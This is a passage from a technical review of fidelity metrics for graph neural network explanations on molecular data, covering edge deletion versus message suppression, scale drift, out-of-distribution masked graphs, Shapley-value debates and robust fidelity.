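- The weights are *edge-set free*: removing some edges never changes the weights on those that survive.

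The readout must also depend only on the final states of the nodes. The proof goes layer by layer. Both versions of the network start from the same atom features, so they compute the same messages in the first layer. Because the weights don't depend on the edge set, the surviving messages are weighted equally in both versions. Suppression also adds some zeros, but these don't change the aggregator's output. Every atom therefore gets the same new state in both versions, and the argument repeats for the next layer. Since neither operation removes atoms, the readout then pools identical states.

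A GIN meets both conditions because it sums messages with a weight of 1. In the opening example, a sum would give 3 under deletion and 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 under suppression. An average fails the first condition because its divisor still counts the zeros.

Zeroing a message can also differ from deleting its edge when the network takes the maximum of the messages. If the messages are −3, −6 and −9 and the software zeroes the −3, the maximum becomes 0, whereas deletion would give −6. *Differentiable graph-structured models for inverse design of lattice materials* (2023) avoids this by replacing a masked message with the smallest value found on any edge, so that it doesn't affect the maximum.

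A GCN absorbs zeros but fails the second condition, because its weights depend on degrees. Suppose an experimenter removes one of the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in a nitro group. The nitrogen's degree $\tilde d$ falls from 4 to 3. Under structural deletion, the weight on the other oxygen's message rises from 0.35 to $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$, and the weight on the ring carbon's message rises from 0.25 to $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29$. Under suppression, both stay the same. For the first layer of any network that adds up weighted messages, the difference between the two results at node $v$ is:

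$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v) \in E \setminus U} \big[c_{uv}(E \setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi(x_u, x_v)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all arcs, $U$ is the set of removed arcs, and $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the atoms' features. The removed messages don't appear in the formula, so the whole difference comes from messages the experimenter kept. If every message in the example had the value 1, including the nitrogen's message to itself, the nitrogen would receive 1.21 in the intact molecule, 1.03 after deletion and 0.85 after suppression.

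Attention fails the second condition because of its softmax. If the removed message had 40 percent of the attention, deletion divides the first-layer weights on the other messages by 0.6 so that they add up to 1 again, while suppression leaves them adding up to 0.6.

Di Mauro and colleagues removed every possible set of edges from one small graph to see how large the differences could be. They used untrained networks, including GraphSAGE, a GNN that can either add or average its messages.

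| Network | Absorbs zero | Edge-set free | Largest difference in a logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Yes | Yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | Yes | Yes | 0.000 |
| GCN | Yes | No | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | Yes | No | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | No | Yes | 0.410 |

The two GraphSAGE networks share the same parameters, so only the averaging can explain the difference between them. However, failing a condition doesn't guarantee a large difference in fidelity score. The effects of weight changes can cancel out, for example when two messages are 1 and −1 and their weights rise by the same amount.

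### Rankings built with one operation and scored with the other

Many explainers also remove or weaken edges to find out which ones matter. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore tested whether a ranking scores better when the evaluation removes edges the same way the explainer did.

The researchers ranked arcs with Integrated Gradients. This explainer puts a gate on every arc, opens all the gates gradually from 0 to 1 and adds up how strongly the class score responds to each. For the structural ranking, the gates act before the network computes degrees or attention, so a half-open gate counts as half an edge. For the message ranking, they act on the finished messages. The researchers then removed the top 10 to 50 percent of arcs in each ranking, once by structural deletion and once by suppression. They measured how far the logit of the predicted class fell and took the area under this curve,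 which works like Fidelity+ averaged over explanation sizes.

This gives four areas for each network. Let $C_S$ be the structural ranking's lead over the message ranking under structural deletion, and $C_M$ the message ranking's lead under suppression. If the choice of operation did not affect how the rankings compare, the structural ranking would lead by the same amount in both tests, so $C_M$ would equal $-C_S$ and the interaction $D = C_S + C_M$ would be zero. A positive $D$ means that the rankings do better when scored with their own operation.

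The experiment covered nine datasets, with ten training runs at each of four depths for every combination of dataset and network type. All nine GIN combinations served as controls, and there the two operations never differed by more than 0.00001 in the logit, as the theory predicts. After excluding networks that had learned almost nothing on one toxicity dataset, the researchers had eight GCN and three GATv2 combinations left. The interaction was positive in 10 of these 11, and in nine of them each ranking won under its own operation. Four of the 11 show the range of results:

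| Network and dataset | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Mutagenicity | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| GATv2, Mutagenicity | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
| GCN, Synth-Dist | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

On Synth-Dist, an artificial dataset where the class depends on the distance between two houses, the interaction is clearly positive, but the message ranking does better on both tests. On BA-2Motifs, the interaction is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and it changes sign with depth, from 0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

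The unit of removal also affects the results. When the researchers joined the two arcs of each bond and added their scores, each ranking did best under its own operation in all 11 combinations, and the interaction on BA-2Motifs became positive, at 0.332. Some results also changed when the researchers measured the output as the class probability instead of the logit. The interaction became positive on BA-2Motifs but was no longer positive on another artificial dataset.

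The evidence from GNNExplainer is weaker. PyTorch Geometric's version learns a mask on the finished messages, and Di Mauro and colleagues compared it with one whose mask acts before the network computes degrees or attention. In only four of the 11 combinations did each version score higher than the other under its own operation. Restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often produced quite different rankings, and longer training, up to 1,600 steps, didn't make them stable. The researchers also scored the same GNNExplainer rankings with both operations, a simpler test that doesn't depend on comparing two unstable explainers. The logit scores clearly differed in seven of the 11 combinations. Suppression gave the larger score in five of these and deletion in two, so no fixed correction could convert one score into the other.

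Di Mauro and colleagues don't consider either operation the correct one. Deletion suits asking what the network would predict if a bond were absent, while suppression suits asking what the message along a bond contributes. They also don't treat a larger area as proof of a better explanation, since it shows only that the output is sensitive to that operation. Their sample is limited because all three GATv2 combinations use molecules, so the experiment can't separate the effect of attention from that of the data. They also chose the logit as their main measure only after discarding an earlier run.

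Even so, the results undermine many comparisons between explainers. If one explainer ranks edges by deletion and another by suppression, the evaluator's choice between the two operations can determine which explainer looks more faithful. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting the operation, the output measure, the class and the unit of removal with every fidelity score, and testing both operations when it isn't clear from the question which to use.

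### Scale drift

Zeroing messages also makes the signals inside the network smaller. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, call this effect scale drift. They studied element-wise masking, which multiplies each message by its mask value $m_e$ and becomes message suppression when the value is 0. They measure a layer's scale as the average squared length of its messages. If $\eta_e$ is the share of the total squared length that edge $e$ carries, masking changes the scale by the factor:

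$$\frac{\text{scale after masking}}{\text{scale before masking}} = 1 - \sum_e (1 - m_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

If 30 bonds carry equal shares and the mask keeps only three, the factor is 1 − 27/30 = 0.1. A soft mask of 0.5 on every bond gives 0.25. The prediction may then change because the messages are so weak, regardless of what information the masked bonds carried. In a GIN, structural deletion is equivalent to masking, so it has the same effect on the atoms' states. In the opening example, deletion shrinks the average less, from 6 to 3 instead of to 1.

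Luo, Yin and colleagues also argue that the drift accumulates with depth. Their proof calculates how much each layer would shrink the signal if it received its normal inputs, then adds the logarithms of these factors. The total must grow with the number of layers, but that doesn't prove the signal in a real masked network keeps shrinking, because later layers can amplify it. Their measurements on GCNs and GINs are more direct evidence. Masking reduced the message scale from the first layer on, and the gap persisted or widened in later layers. This happened even when they masked everything except the known motif, so a poor choice of edges can't be the cause.

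Their alternative, noise corruption, replaces part of each message with random noise of the same length. Writing $\psi_e$ for the original message and $\varepsilon_e$ for a vector of equal length in a random direction, the new message is:

$$\tilde\psi_e = \sqrt{m_e}\,\psi_e + \sqrt{1-m_e}\,\varepsilon_e$$

A mask value of 1 leaves the message intact, and a value of 0 replaces it completely with noise. The square roots keep the expected squared length of each message constant, because the noise is as likely to point against the message as along it.

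But this doesn't keep the combined signal constant. With single numbers, a random direction is a random sign, so corrupting the 6 and the 9 in the opening example gives an average of 6, 2, 0 or −4 with equal probability. Their mean is 1, the same as under suppression. Noise corruption stops individual messages from shrinking, but it makes the output random, so the network has to run many times.

NICE, the explainer built on this idea, learns how much of each bond's original message it must restore to preserve the prediction. Both directions of a bond share one mask value. The researchers compared NICE with other explainers on eight molecular tasks with known motifs, using GINs. Its average AUC for finding the motif's bonds was 84.0 percent, versus 76.4 percent for the best competitor. This AUC measures agreement with the motif. NICE also has a new training objective and a new way of scoring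 bonds, so the gain can't be attributed to the noise alone.

Direct comparisons of noise and masking gave mixed results. On two tasks about rings in molecules, when the experimenters kept only the known motif, the log-probability of the predicted class dropped an average of 78.8 percent less with noise than with masking. On four other datasets, noise usually kept the network's internal representation closer to the original, but the prediction dropped more than under masking in six of eight comparisons. Luo, Yin and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that changes in random directions can still push a network across its decision boundary.

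A fidelity metric has to separate good explanations from bad ones, and a smaller drop in the prediction doesn't guarantee that. On the task of detecting molecules with more than four rings, keeping the known motif gave a drop of 0.57 under masking, and keeping random bonds gave 0.59. Under noise corruption, the drops were 0.02 and 0.04. Noise nearly eliminated the drop, but neither method clearly separated the motif from random bonds. The task is a hard test because the motif covers about 61 percent of the bonds, so a random selection of the same size overlaps heavily with it.

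## Why masked molecules are out of distribution and how this distorts the score

Another problem with masking, besides weakened messages, is that deleting bonds usually leaves a graph that doesn't describe a molecule that could exist.

### What is wrong with half a molecule

Suppose the ring in the invented molecule is benzene, which makes the whole molecule nitrobenzene. Leaving out hydrogens, it has nine atoms and nine bonds. For Fidelity−, the experimenter keeps the three nitro bonds and deletes the six in the ring. This leaves the two oxygens, the nitrogen and one carbon connected, and the other five carbons without any bonds. For Fidelity+, the experimenter deletes the three nitro bonds instead, which leaves the ring whole and the nitrogen and both oxygens without any bonds.

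Both graphs break the rules of valence, which fix how many bonds an atom forms. Carbon normally forms four, counting a double bond as two. Removing the nitro group leaves one ring carbon a bond short. A chemist would add a hydrogen to get benzene, but the software adds nothing. The remaining fragment is too reactive to exist as a stable compound, so it wouldn't appear in a dataset of tested molecules.

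The atom features cause another mismatch if the software computes them from the intact molecule and doesn't update them after masking. Gilmer and colleagues' features include an atom's hydrogen count and whether it is aromatic. In the Fidelity− graph, each floating carbon would still be labelled aromatic with one hydrogen, although it is no longer in a ring. If the features also include degree, the carbon next to the nitrogen would be listed with three bonds when it has only one in the graph. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the same fault in tabular data. If one feature is always the product of two others, changing it alone creates an inconsistent input, and the model has learned little about such inputs.

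How unusual the masked graph is depends on what the input records. Suppose the features contain only the element, the graph leaves out hydrogens and bond types, and the experimenter discards atoms left unconnected. Then the Fidelity+ and Fidelity− graphs are identical to those of two real molecules, benzene and nitromethane respectively. But nitromethane has only four atoms in this representation, and the larger MUTAG dataset averages about 30 atoms per molecule, so a network trained on it would have had few, if any, examples that small.

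Small explanations therefore affect the two scores unequally. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) reports that the known motifs cover about 4 percent of the edges in its MUTAG data. Scoring an explanation that matches these motifs exactly would mean deleting about 4 percent of the edges for Fidelity+ and 96 percent for Fidelity−.

Keeping the structure and setting the atoms' features to zero doesn't solve the problem. Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, tested this with pairs of molecules that share a substructure but differ strongly in the solubility a GIN predicts. They zeroed the features of all atoms outside the shared part. If this had hidden those atoms completely, the two predictions would have become equal. Instead, 62 to 74 percent of the average difference remained, depending on how the hidden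 fragments were attached. The network could still respond to the size and shape of the part that was supposed to be hidden. Its internal representations of the zeroed molecules also often fell outside the region that ordinary test molecules occupied.

Chemists who use fidelity have also noticed this problem. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) calls the masked molecule an "artificial reference point" and warns against relying on the network's prediction for it. It reports good fidelity scores for its method, but also includes a study in which expert chemists judged the explanations.

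### Accuracy on typical graphs

Networks often generalize beyond their training data, so a strange input doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong output. But Zheng, Shirani and colleagues explain in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* why a network's accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will handle fragments sensibly.

A good classifier outputs probabilities close to the correct ones on average, where the average runs over graphs as they occur in the data. Graphs that almost never occur hardly count. Let $\varepsilon$ be the network's average error, measured as the distance between its probabilities and the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1. If $A$ is any group of graphs and $P(A)$ is its share of the data, then:

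$$\text{average error on } A \ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{P(A)}$$

If a network's average error is 0.02, its error on a group that makes up half the data can't exceed 0.04. For a group that makes up a millionth of the data, the same calculation gives a limit of 20,000, which has no effect because the error can't exceed 1. The network could be wrong about every graph in that group without noticeably changing its accuracy.

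Masked graphs belong to such groups. As Zheng and colleagues point out, in many applications the explanation would rarely or never occur as a whole graph. If the network is accurate, the first term in each fidelity formula, its output on the intact graph, is reliable, but the second term, its output on the masked graph, may not be. This argument shows only that large errors are possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether they occur.

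### Lost information and the model's error

If the network does make errors on masked graphs, they go straight into the score. Let $r_c(H)$ be the probability of class $c$ among all molecules that contain the bonds $H$, drawn from the same source as the training data. For one molecule, Fidelity+ then splits into two parts:

$$p_c(G) - p_c(G\setminus S) \;=\; \underbrace{\big[p_c(G) - r_c(G\setminus S)\big]}_{\text{lost information}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big[r_c(G\setminus S) - p_c(G\setminus S)\big]}_{\text{error on the masked graph}}$$

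Removing the nitro bonds from the invented molecule lowers the network's probability for "mutagenic" from 0.90 to 0.30, giving a score of 0.60. Suppose 55 percent of the molecules containing the remaining bonds are mutagenic. A prediction based only on those bonds should then be 0.55. Of the 0.60, 0.35 (0.90 − 0.55) comes from the information the nitro bonds carried, and 0.25 (0.55 − 0.30) comes from the network's error.

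Fidelity− splits the same way, with $G_S$ in place of $G \setminus S$. The network gave the nitro bonds alone 0.55, so Fidelity− was 0.35. If 85 percent of the molecules that contain these bonds are mutagenic, 0.05 of the 0.35 is lost information and 0.30 is error. The explanation would then be almost sufficient, and its mediocre score would come mainly from the network's error on a tiny fragment.

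The error depends on what is left of the molecule, so it doesn't cancel out when comparing explainers that select different bonds. Suppose another explanation for the same molecule has 0.45 of lost information and an error of 0.05. Its Fidelity+ is 0.50, lower than the nitro bonds' 0.60, even though its bonds carry more information. The error can also be negative. If the network had predicted 0.65 instead of 0.30 for the molecule without its nitro bonds, Fidelity+ would have been only 0.25, less than the 0.35 of information lost.

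This split is hard to measure for real molecules. Estimating $r_c$ requires collecting many molecules that contain the same remaining bonds and counting how many are mutagenic. If 27 of the 30 bonds remain, the original may be the only such molecule in the dataset.

### "Present" and "nothing else present"

Even a network that made no mistakes about masked graphs could give an output different from $r_c$. The probability $r_c$ is conditioned on certain bonds being present, with the rest of the molecule unknown, but in the masked graph the rest is missing. For example, many compounds contain a benzene ring, including nitrobenzene, but a masked graph with only the ring represents benzene itself. Measuring lost information requires treating the deleted bonds as unknown, and an ordinary GNN has no way to represent an unknown bond.

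Zheng and colleagues consider an explanation $S$ good if, once we know that a graph $G$ contains it, the rest of the graph adds almost nothing to what we know about the graph's class $c$. This definition concerns $P(c \mid S \subseteq G)$. Fidelity− instead tests the network on a graph that consists of the explanation alone, which corresponds to $P(c \mid G = S)$.

The "error" of 0.25 in the example may therefore include more than mistakes. Suppose the correct probability for the remaining graph as it stands is 0.40. Then 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 comes from the difference between the two questions, and 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 is the network's mistake. If the masked graph is chemically impossible, the second question has no correct answer, because no one could test the compound.

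Zheng and colleagues give an artificial example where the metric fails even though the classifier makes no mistakes. They start with a random graph on $n$ nodes and, with probability $q$, add a particular ring through all the nodes. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains the ring and has at least about half the expected number of edges, and to class 0 otherwise. The classifier follows this rule exactly.

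For large $n$, almost every graph has enough edges, so the ring determines the class and is the ideal explanation. Removing it from a class-1 graph changes the prediction to 0, as it should. But keeping only the ring also changes the prediction to 0, because $n$ edges are far too few. On class-0 graphs, nothing changes. Accordingly:

$$\text{Fidelity}^{+} = q \qquad \text{Fidelity}^{-} = q \qquad \text{Fidelity}^{+} - \text{Fidelity}^{-} = 0$$

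Now suppose an explainer returns a random half of the edges. The ring is almost certain to lose some edges whether the experimenter keeps this half or deletes it, so both scores are again $q$ and their difference is 0. The paper gives the random explainer a difference of $2q - 1$, which would put it ahead of the ideal one when $q$ is above one half, but the paper's own definitions lead to a tie. The metric therefore can't distinguish a perfect explanation from a random one. The example depends on a rule that assigns every small graph to class 0, but a trained network could easily behave that way if its training data contained no small graphs.

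### The evidence from GInX-Eval

Amara and colleagues looked for signs of the problem in trained networks before proposing a remedy that involves fine-tuning the network on masked graphs. Their "faithfulness" score is 1 minus Fidelity−, which they compute from absolute changes in the true class's probability, so higher is better. Besides ordinary explainers, they scored three reference explanations. Truth selects the known motif, Random gives each edge a random weight, and Inverse reverses Truth's weights, so the edges outside the motif rank first.

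Amara and colleagues plotted MUTAG molecules and their explanations in two dimensions, using the vector that a GIN computes for a whole graph just after the readout. The explanations of toxic molecules lay closer to the non-toxic molecules, and the network classified these fragments as non-toxic. They conclude that the network has not learned about such graphs.

The plots are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. t-SNE and UMAP, which produced the plots, can distort distances, and the paper reports no distances between the original vectors. The explanations may also have been insufficient for the network to predict toxicity, in which case "non-toxic" would be a fair result. Fragments that are plotted among real non-toxic molecules aren't obviously outside the training distribution, at least as the network represents it. They may just lack the features the network uses to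 predict toxicity.

On BA-2Motifs, Random got the highest faithfulness score. On MNISTbin, a dataset of graphs made from images of handwritten digits, Inverse scored highest by a wide margin, although it ranks the motif last. Truth scored only about 0.5 on every dataset with a known motif except Benzene.

However, the explanations differed in size. The researchers scored the three reference explanations on their full masks but cut each explainer's mask to its top ten edges. The motif covers about 24 percent of the edges in MNISTbin, so Inverse kept roughly three quarters of each graph. Random gives nearly every edge a positive weight, so its full mask can include almost the whole graph. Keeping more of the graph tends to improve Fidelity−, so both wins could be due to size alone.

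Truth's low scores could be an artifact of isolating the motifs. With two equally common classes, a network that confidently put every isolated motif in the same class would produce a score of 0.5. But the scores could also be low because the network never relied on the motifs, and Amara and colleagues acknowledge that the metric can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The top three methods also changed between hard and soft explanations on every dataset except Benzene. Amara and colleagues say that the distribution problem makes these changes impossible to interpret. But Di Mauro and colleagues found that the choice of removal operation can alter a ranking for other reasons.

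A better test in the same paper removes the unimportant edges first. In BA-HouseGrid, an artificial dataset, the class depends on whether a graph contains a house or a grid. Amara and colleagues deleted edges in the order given by Inverse, which leaves the house or grid until last. Accuracy fell even while this motif was intact and the graph still contained everything needed to classify it. When they fine-tuned the network on graphs reduced in this way, accuracy stayed the same, which confirms that the information was still there. In terms of the split, the whole drop was error, with no lost information. The original network also lost accuracy in this test on MUTAG, and fine-tuning again prevented it. The MUTAG result is less conclusive, because edges outside the known motif may also help to predict whether a real molecule is mutagenic.

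### True to the model or true to the data

A serious objection to calling any of this an error is that a fidelity metric is supposed to describe the network, and the network does output 0.30 for the molecule without its nitro bonds. Its output on strange inputs is part of its behaviour, and someone who wants to know how it responds to damaged or unusual molecules may be interested in exactly that number.

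Researchers have debated this point at length for Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output, so it needs an output when only some inputs are known. The interventional approach fills in the missing inputs without regard to the known ones, even if the combination is impossible. The observational, or conditional, approach fills them in with values that fit the known ones. Deleting bonds resembles the interventional approach, while $r_c$ belongs with the conditional one.

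Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for intervention on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever their relationship in the outside world, so we should change an input and see how the output changes. In their example, two binary inputs are always equal, and the model returns the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the conditional approach gives them equal credit, because knowing either one reveals the other, while the interventional approach gives all the credit to the first. A network might similarly respond to only one of two bonds that always occur together, and no test confined to realistic molecules could show which.

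Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, concluded that the choice between interventional and conditional feature rankings depends on the application. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, then changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, which is therefore more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change. They also used gene measurements from leukemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the true genes because it shared credit among correlated genes, while the model used only some of them. That makes it more useful to a biologist, who cares about the genes rather than one particular model. They considered being true to the model the better choice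 for most uses of explainable AI, and this view favours plain deletion.

The main reply is that intervention may not tell us much about the model either. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that testing a model on unrealistic combinations of features isn't a controlled study of how it works, because the model wasn't trained on them and may behave erratically. In an artificial task they built, a model detected every outlier, but the interventional explanations attributed a quarter of the outliers to the wrong features at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The method had created new outliers by combining features from different data points, and the model responded to those.

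They also trained a network to predict people's incomes, then fine-tuned it to reduce its dependence on the sex input. The two versions made the same predictions for 98.5 percent of the data. The interventional approach assigned no importance to the sex input in the second version, while the conditional approach gave similar explanations for both. Frye and colleagues argue that the interventional result hides a bias that remains. Janzing and colleagues' argument suggests instead that the second network has stopped using the sex input and gets the same information from other inputs. Both can be true, since a network can ignore the sex input in its calculation while its predictions still depend on sex in the population.

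Both approaches have problems, and Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". The conditional approach requires a model of how all the inputs are related and can credit inputs that the network ignores. The interventional approach depends on network behaviour that may be unrelated to the prediction being explained. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) illustrates the second problem with an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many black pixels "dog". If the explanation method blacks out pixels, this tendency can strongly affect the explanation for a real picture of a dog. A GNN that labels every small fragment "non-mutagenic" would affect Fidelity− in the same way.

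In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) propose a compromise that fixes the known inputs by intervention and then averages the model's output only over realistic combinations. Two of the three had argued for plain intervention in 2019. The new method ignores what the model does with impossible inputs, but someone has to decide which inputs count as realistic. Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that researchers should report how they define a missing feature.

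The objection holds if fidelity is meant to describe what the network outputs for the damaged graph, which the invented molecule's Fidelity+ of 0.60 does exactly. But people usually read the score as a measure of how much the nitro bonds contributed to the prediction for the intact molecule. Although the 0.25 that comes from the network's reaction to a broken molecule is a fact about the network, it doesn't measure that contribution.

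Chen and colleagues note that the conflict disappears when the inputs are independent, because every combination is then realistic and both approaches give the same credit. Zheng and colleagues prove a similar result for graphs. They assume that edges occur independently, that a fixed motif determines the class, and that the network makes no errors. Under these assumptions, Fidelity+ minus Fidelity− correctly ranks explainers by how often they find the motif. Molecules don't meet the independence assumption, because valence makes each atom's bonds depend on one another.

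## Removing a random fraction of the edges: robust fidelity

Deleting a whole explanation, or everything except the explanation, takes a molecule far from the training data, but deleting one or two bonds changes it much less. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* therefore proposes robust fidelity, a metric that averages the results of many random deletions, each removing a small share of the edges. The metric needs only the network's outputs, so it also works for a network that the evaluator can't retrain or inspect.

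### The procedure

For one molecule, robust Fidelity+ takes four steps:

1. Mark each edge of the explanation for deletion with probability α+, independently of the others.
2. Delete the marked edges, leave the rest of the molecule as it is, and run the network.
3. Subtract the new probability of the reference class from its probability on the intact molecule.
4. Repeat with new random draws, 50 times in the paper's experiments, and average the differences.

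Robust Fidelity− deletes edges from the complement instead, each with probability α−, and leaves the explanation whole. Over $N$ graphs, the two scores are:

$$\text{RFid}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(p_{c_i}(G_i) - \mathbb{E}\big[p_{c_i}(G_i \setminus R_i)\big]\Big) \qquad \text{RFid}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(p_{c_i}(G_i) - \mathbb{E}\big[p_{c_i}(G_i \setminus Q_i)\big]\Big)$$

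Here $R_i$ is the random set of edges deleted from the explanation $S_i$, $Q_i$ is the random set deleted from the complement, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over draws. If α+ and α− are both 1, $R_i$ is always the whole explanation and $Q_i$ the whole complement, so the formulas become the original Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. If both are 0, no edges are deleted and every explanation scores 0.

In the paper's notation, α₁ is the same as α+, but α₂ is the fraction of the complement that the experimenter keeps, so α− = 1 − α₂. The paper's usual setting of α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9 therefore means that α+ and α− are both 0.1.

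Even when edges are chosen at random, the output can depend on how they are removed. Di Mauro and colleagues showed that structural deletion and message suppression give different outputs in a GCN. In a GIN, the two methods give the same output.

### The cost for a two-edge explanation

Zheng and colleagues count the nitro group in MUTAG as two edges, the bonds from the nitrogen to the oxygens. With α+ = 0.1, both bonds survive in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of samples. Exactly one disappears in 18 percent, and both in 1 percent. Suppose that losing either bond, or both, lowers the probability of "mutagenic" by 0.60. Then:

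$$\text{RFid}^{+} = 0.81 \times 0 + 0.19 \times 0.60 = 0.114$$

The original Fidelity+ would be 0.60. The explanation is equally good in both cases, and the robust score is lower only because most samples leave the molecule intact. A robust score therefore can't be compared with an original one, or with a robust score at another α+.

Most of the computation is also wasted, because about 40 of 50 samples leave the molecule unchanged. The standard error of the score for one molecule is $0.60\sqrt{0.19 \times 0.81/50} \approx 0.033$, more than a quarter of the score itself, although averaging over many molecules reduces it. Zheng and colleagues repeated the measurement ten times at each of several sample counts between 10 and 100. As the count rose, the mean hardly changed and the spread narrowed.

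Sampling isn't necessary for such small explanations. Two edges have only four subsets, so an evaluator could run the network once on each and weight the results by 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. Even the six-edge house in BA-2Motifs has only 64 subsets. The complement usually has far too many subsets to evaluate them all.

Rounding can make the problem worse. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) describe the same metric as removing a fixed number of elements, equal to α+ times the size of the explanation, rounded down. For a two-edge explanation at α+ = 0.1, 0.2 rounds down to 0, so the metric would remove no edges and every two-edge explanation would score exactly 0.

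In the robust fidelity paper, the robust metrics took between 4 and 17 times as long to compute as the original ones across four datasets and two types of network. With a GCN on MUTAG, for example, scoring the known motifs took 57 seconds with the original metrics and 302 seconds with the robust ones.

### What the theory aims at

A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the relevant information. Zheng and colleagues define a good explanation as a subgraph that is nearly sufficient for the class and small compared with the whole graph. They measure the shortfall from sufficiency with mutual information, which is 0 if the rest of the graph adds no information about the class.

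The class in this definition can be the true label or the network's prediction, and the two versions can give completely different results. If a network ignores its input and always gives the same answer, the empty explanation is perfect for its predictions, however hard the task is. Zheng and colleagues prove that the two versions nearly agree for accurate networks, provided that any graph containing another graph's explanation has that same explanation itself. They consider this true of the motifs in MUTAG. But a molecule with both a nitro and an amino group contains the explanation of a molecule with only the nitro group, and its own explanation would normally include both groups.

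Nobody can compute the mutual information for real molecules, because it depends on the probabilities of all possible graphs, so fidelity serves as a substitute. Zheng and colleagues call a fidelity metric "well-behaved" if it ranks explainers in the same order as the mutual information does. The definition concerns only the order, so a well-behaved metric's scores may mean little on their own.

The original Fidelity+ minus Fidelity− is well-behaved under the assumptions already described: independent edges, one fixed motif and an error-free network. This result, Proposition 2, compares only explainers that return the entire motif with some probability $p$ and otherwise return nothing. If a fraction $q$ of the graphs contain the motif, the scores are easy to work out:

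$$\text{Fidelity}^{+} - \text{Fidelity}^{-} = qp - q(1-p) = q(2p-1)$$

The difference rises with $p$, as it should. In the same setting, robust fidelity multiplies it by the chance that random deletion breaks the motif, which is $b = 1-(1-\alpha)^{|S|}$ if both removal rates equal α:

$$\text{RFid}^{+} - \text{RFid}^{-} = q\,b\,(2p-1)$$

At a rate of 0.1, $b$ is 0.47 for a house and 0.19 for a two-edge nitro group. The ranking of explainers stays the same, but the differences between them shrink. Partial removal therefore has a drawback and no benefit if the network handles every fragment correctly. It can help only if the network makes fewer mistakes on slightly damaged graphs than on badly damaged ones.

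### Errors that grow with edit distance

Proposition 3 makes exactly this assumption. Each class now has its own motif, and a set of typical graphs accounts for nearly all the data. For any graph, let $d$ be its edit distance from the nearest typical graph, meaning the number of edges that differ. The network agrees with the best possible classifier with probability:

$$\left(\frac{1}{d+1}\right)^{\delta}$$

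The number δ sets how fast the network deteriorates. If δ is 0.1, the network agrees 93 percent of the time on graphs one edge away from typical and 72 percent of the time on graphs 27 edges away, which is the distance between a 30-bond molecule and a three-bond fragment of it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the robust difference is well-behaved when graphs are large and δ is small enough.

The proof doesn't fully support this conclusion. It uses a removal rate of $k/(2n^2)$, where $n$ is the number of nodes and $k$ must be smaller than the number of edges in the smallest motif. For BA-2Motifs, with 25 nodes and a five-edge ring, that rate is at most 0.0032, about a thirtieth of the rate in the experiments. At 0.0032, a house survives intact in 98 percent of samples, yet the proof assumes that a correctly identified motif is broken in every sample. The proof also shows only that a lower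 bound on the score rises with $p$, which doesn't guarantee that the score itself rises. The formula with $b$ suggests that the conclusion can still hold if the network's errors on slightly damaged graphs are small compared with $b$.

Edit distance is also a doubtful measure of how far out of distribution a molecular graph is. Disconnecting one oxygen from a nitro group removes only one edge, but it breaks the rules of valence just as a larger deletion does.

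Zheng and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to check how unusual the partly masked graphs are. They compressed each BA-2Motifs graph to two numbers and plotted the results. Isolated motifs and complements lay apart from the ordinary graphs, while graphs that had lost 10 percent of the edges in the motif or the complement lay among them. The KL divergence from the ordinary graphs was large for complete removal and small for removal rates near 0.1. However, the autoencoder's input is the adjacency matrix, a table of which nodes are joined, and one missing edge barely changes a 25-by-25 table. The plots therefore show that the graphs have similar adjacency matrices, but not that the GNN responds to them similarly.

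### The experiment with corrupted motifs

To test the metric on explanations of known quality, the researchers took the true motif, removed a fraction β₁ of its edges and added a fraction β₂ of the edges outside it. Both fractions took the values 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and they generated ten random explanations for each of the 36 combinations. The edit distance between an explanation and the true motif served as the gold standard.

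In two of the datasets, BA-2Motifs and the larger MUTAG, the network classifies whole graphs. In the other two, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, it classifies single nodes in a large binary tree with rings or three-by-three grids attached. The researchers trained a GCN and a GIN on each dataset.

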